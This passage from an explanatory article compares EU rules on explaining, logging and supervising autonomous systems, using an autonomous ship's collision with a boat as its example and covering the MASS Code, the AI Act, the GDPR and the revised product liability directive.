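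The ruling concerns decisions about people based on their personal data, so it doesn't apply to a ship that misjudges its distance to a boat. But it is still the clearest statement in EU law of what an explanation has to achieve.

### Explaining, logging and supervising

A company can fulfil a duty to keep records or provide supervision without being able to explain anything. The rules treat these duties separately:

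| | Explain | Keep records | Supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (voluntary) | Software explainable to relevant personnel; cause of an alert available on request | At least 30 days | Crew or remote operators able to check and override |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Information for the user (Article 13); explanation for people affected by some decisions (Article 86) | Usually at least six months | Design that allows human oversight (Article 14) |
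| GDPR, automated decisions about people | Meaningful information about the logic involved | No specific period for decision logs | Human review on request, in many cases |

A boat's owner can't learn from a log of thruster commands why an autonomous ship hit the boat, and an officer who can press a stop button may not know why the ship needs to stop. A log is still needed to check any explanation.

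The EU's product liability rules may be the most useful ones for the owner. A revised directive, which covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim against a manufacturer, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A private boat owner could use this to obtain the controller's log and a usable account of it. An expert would still have to rerun the docking to check whether that account was true.
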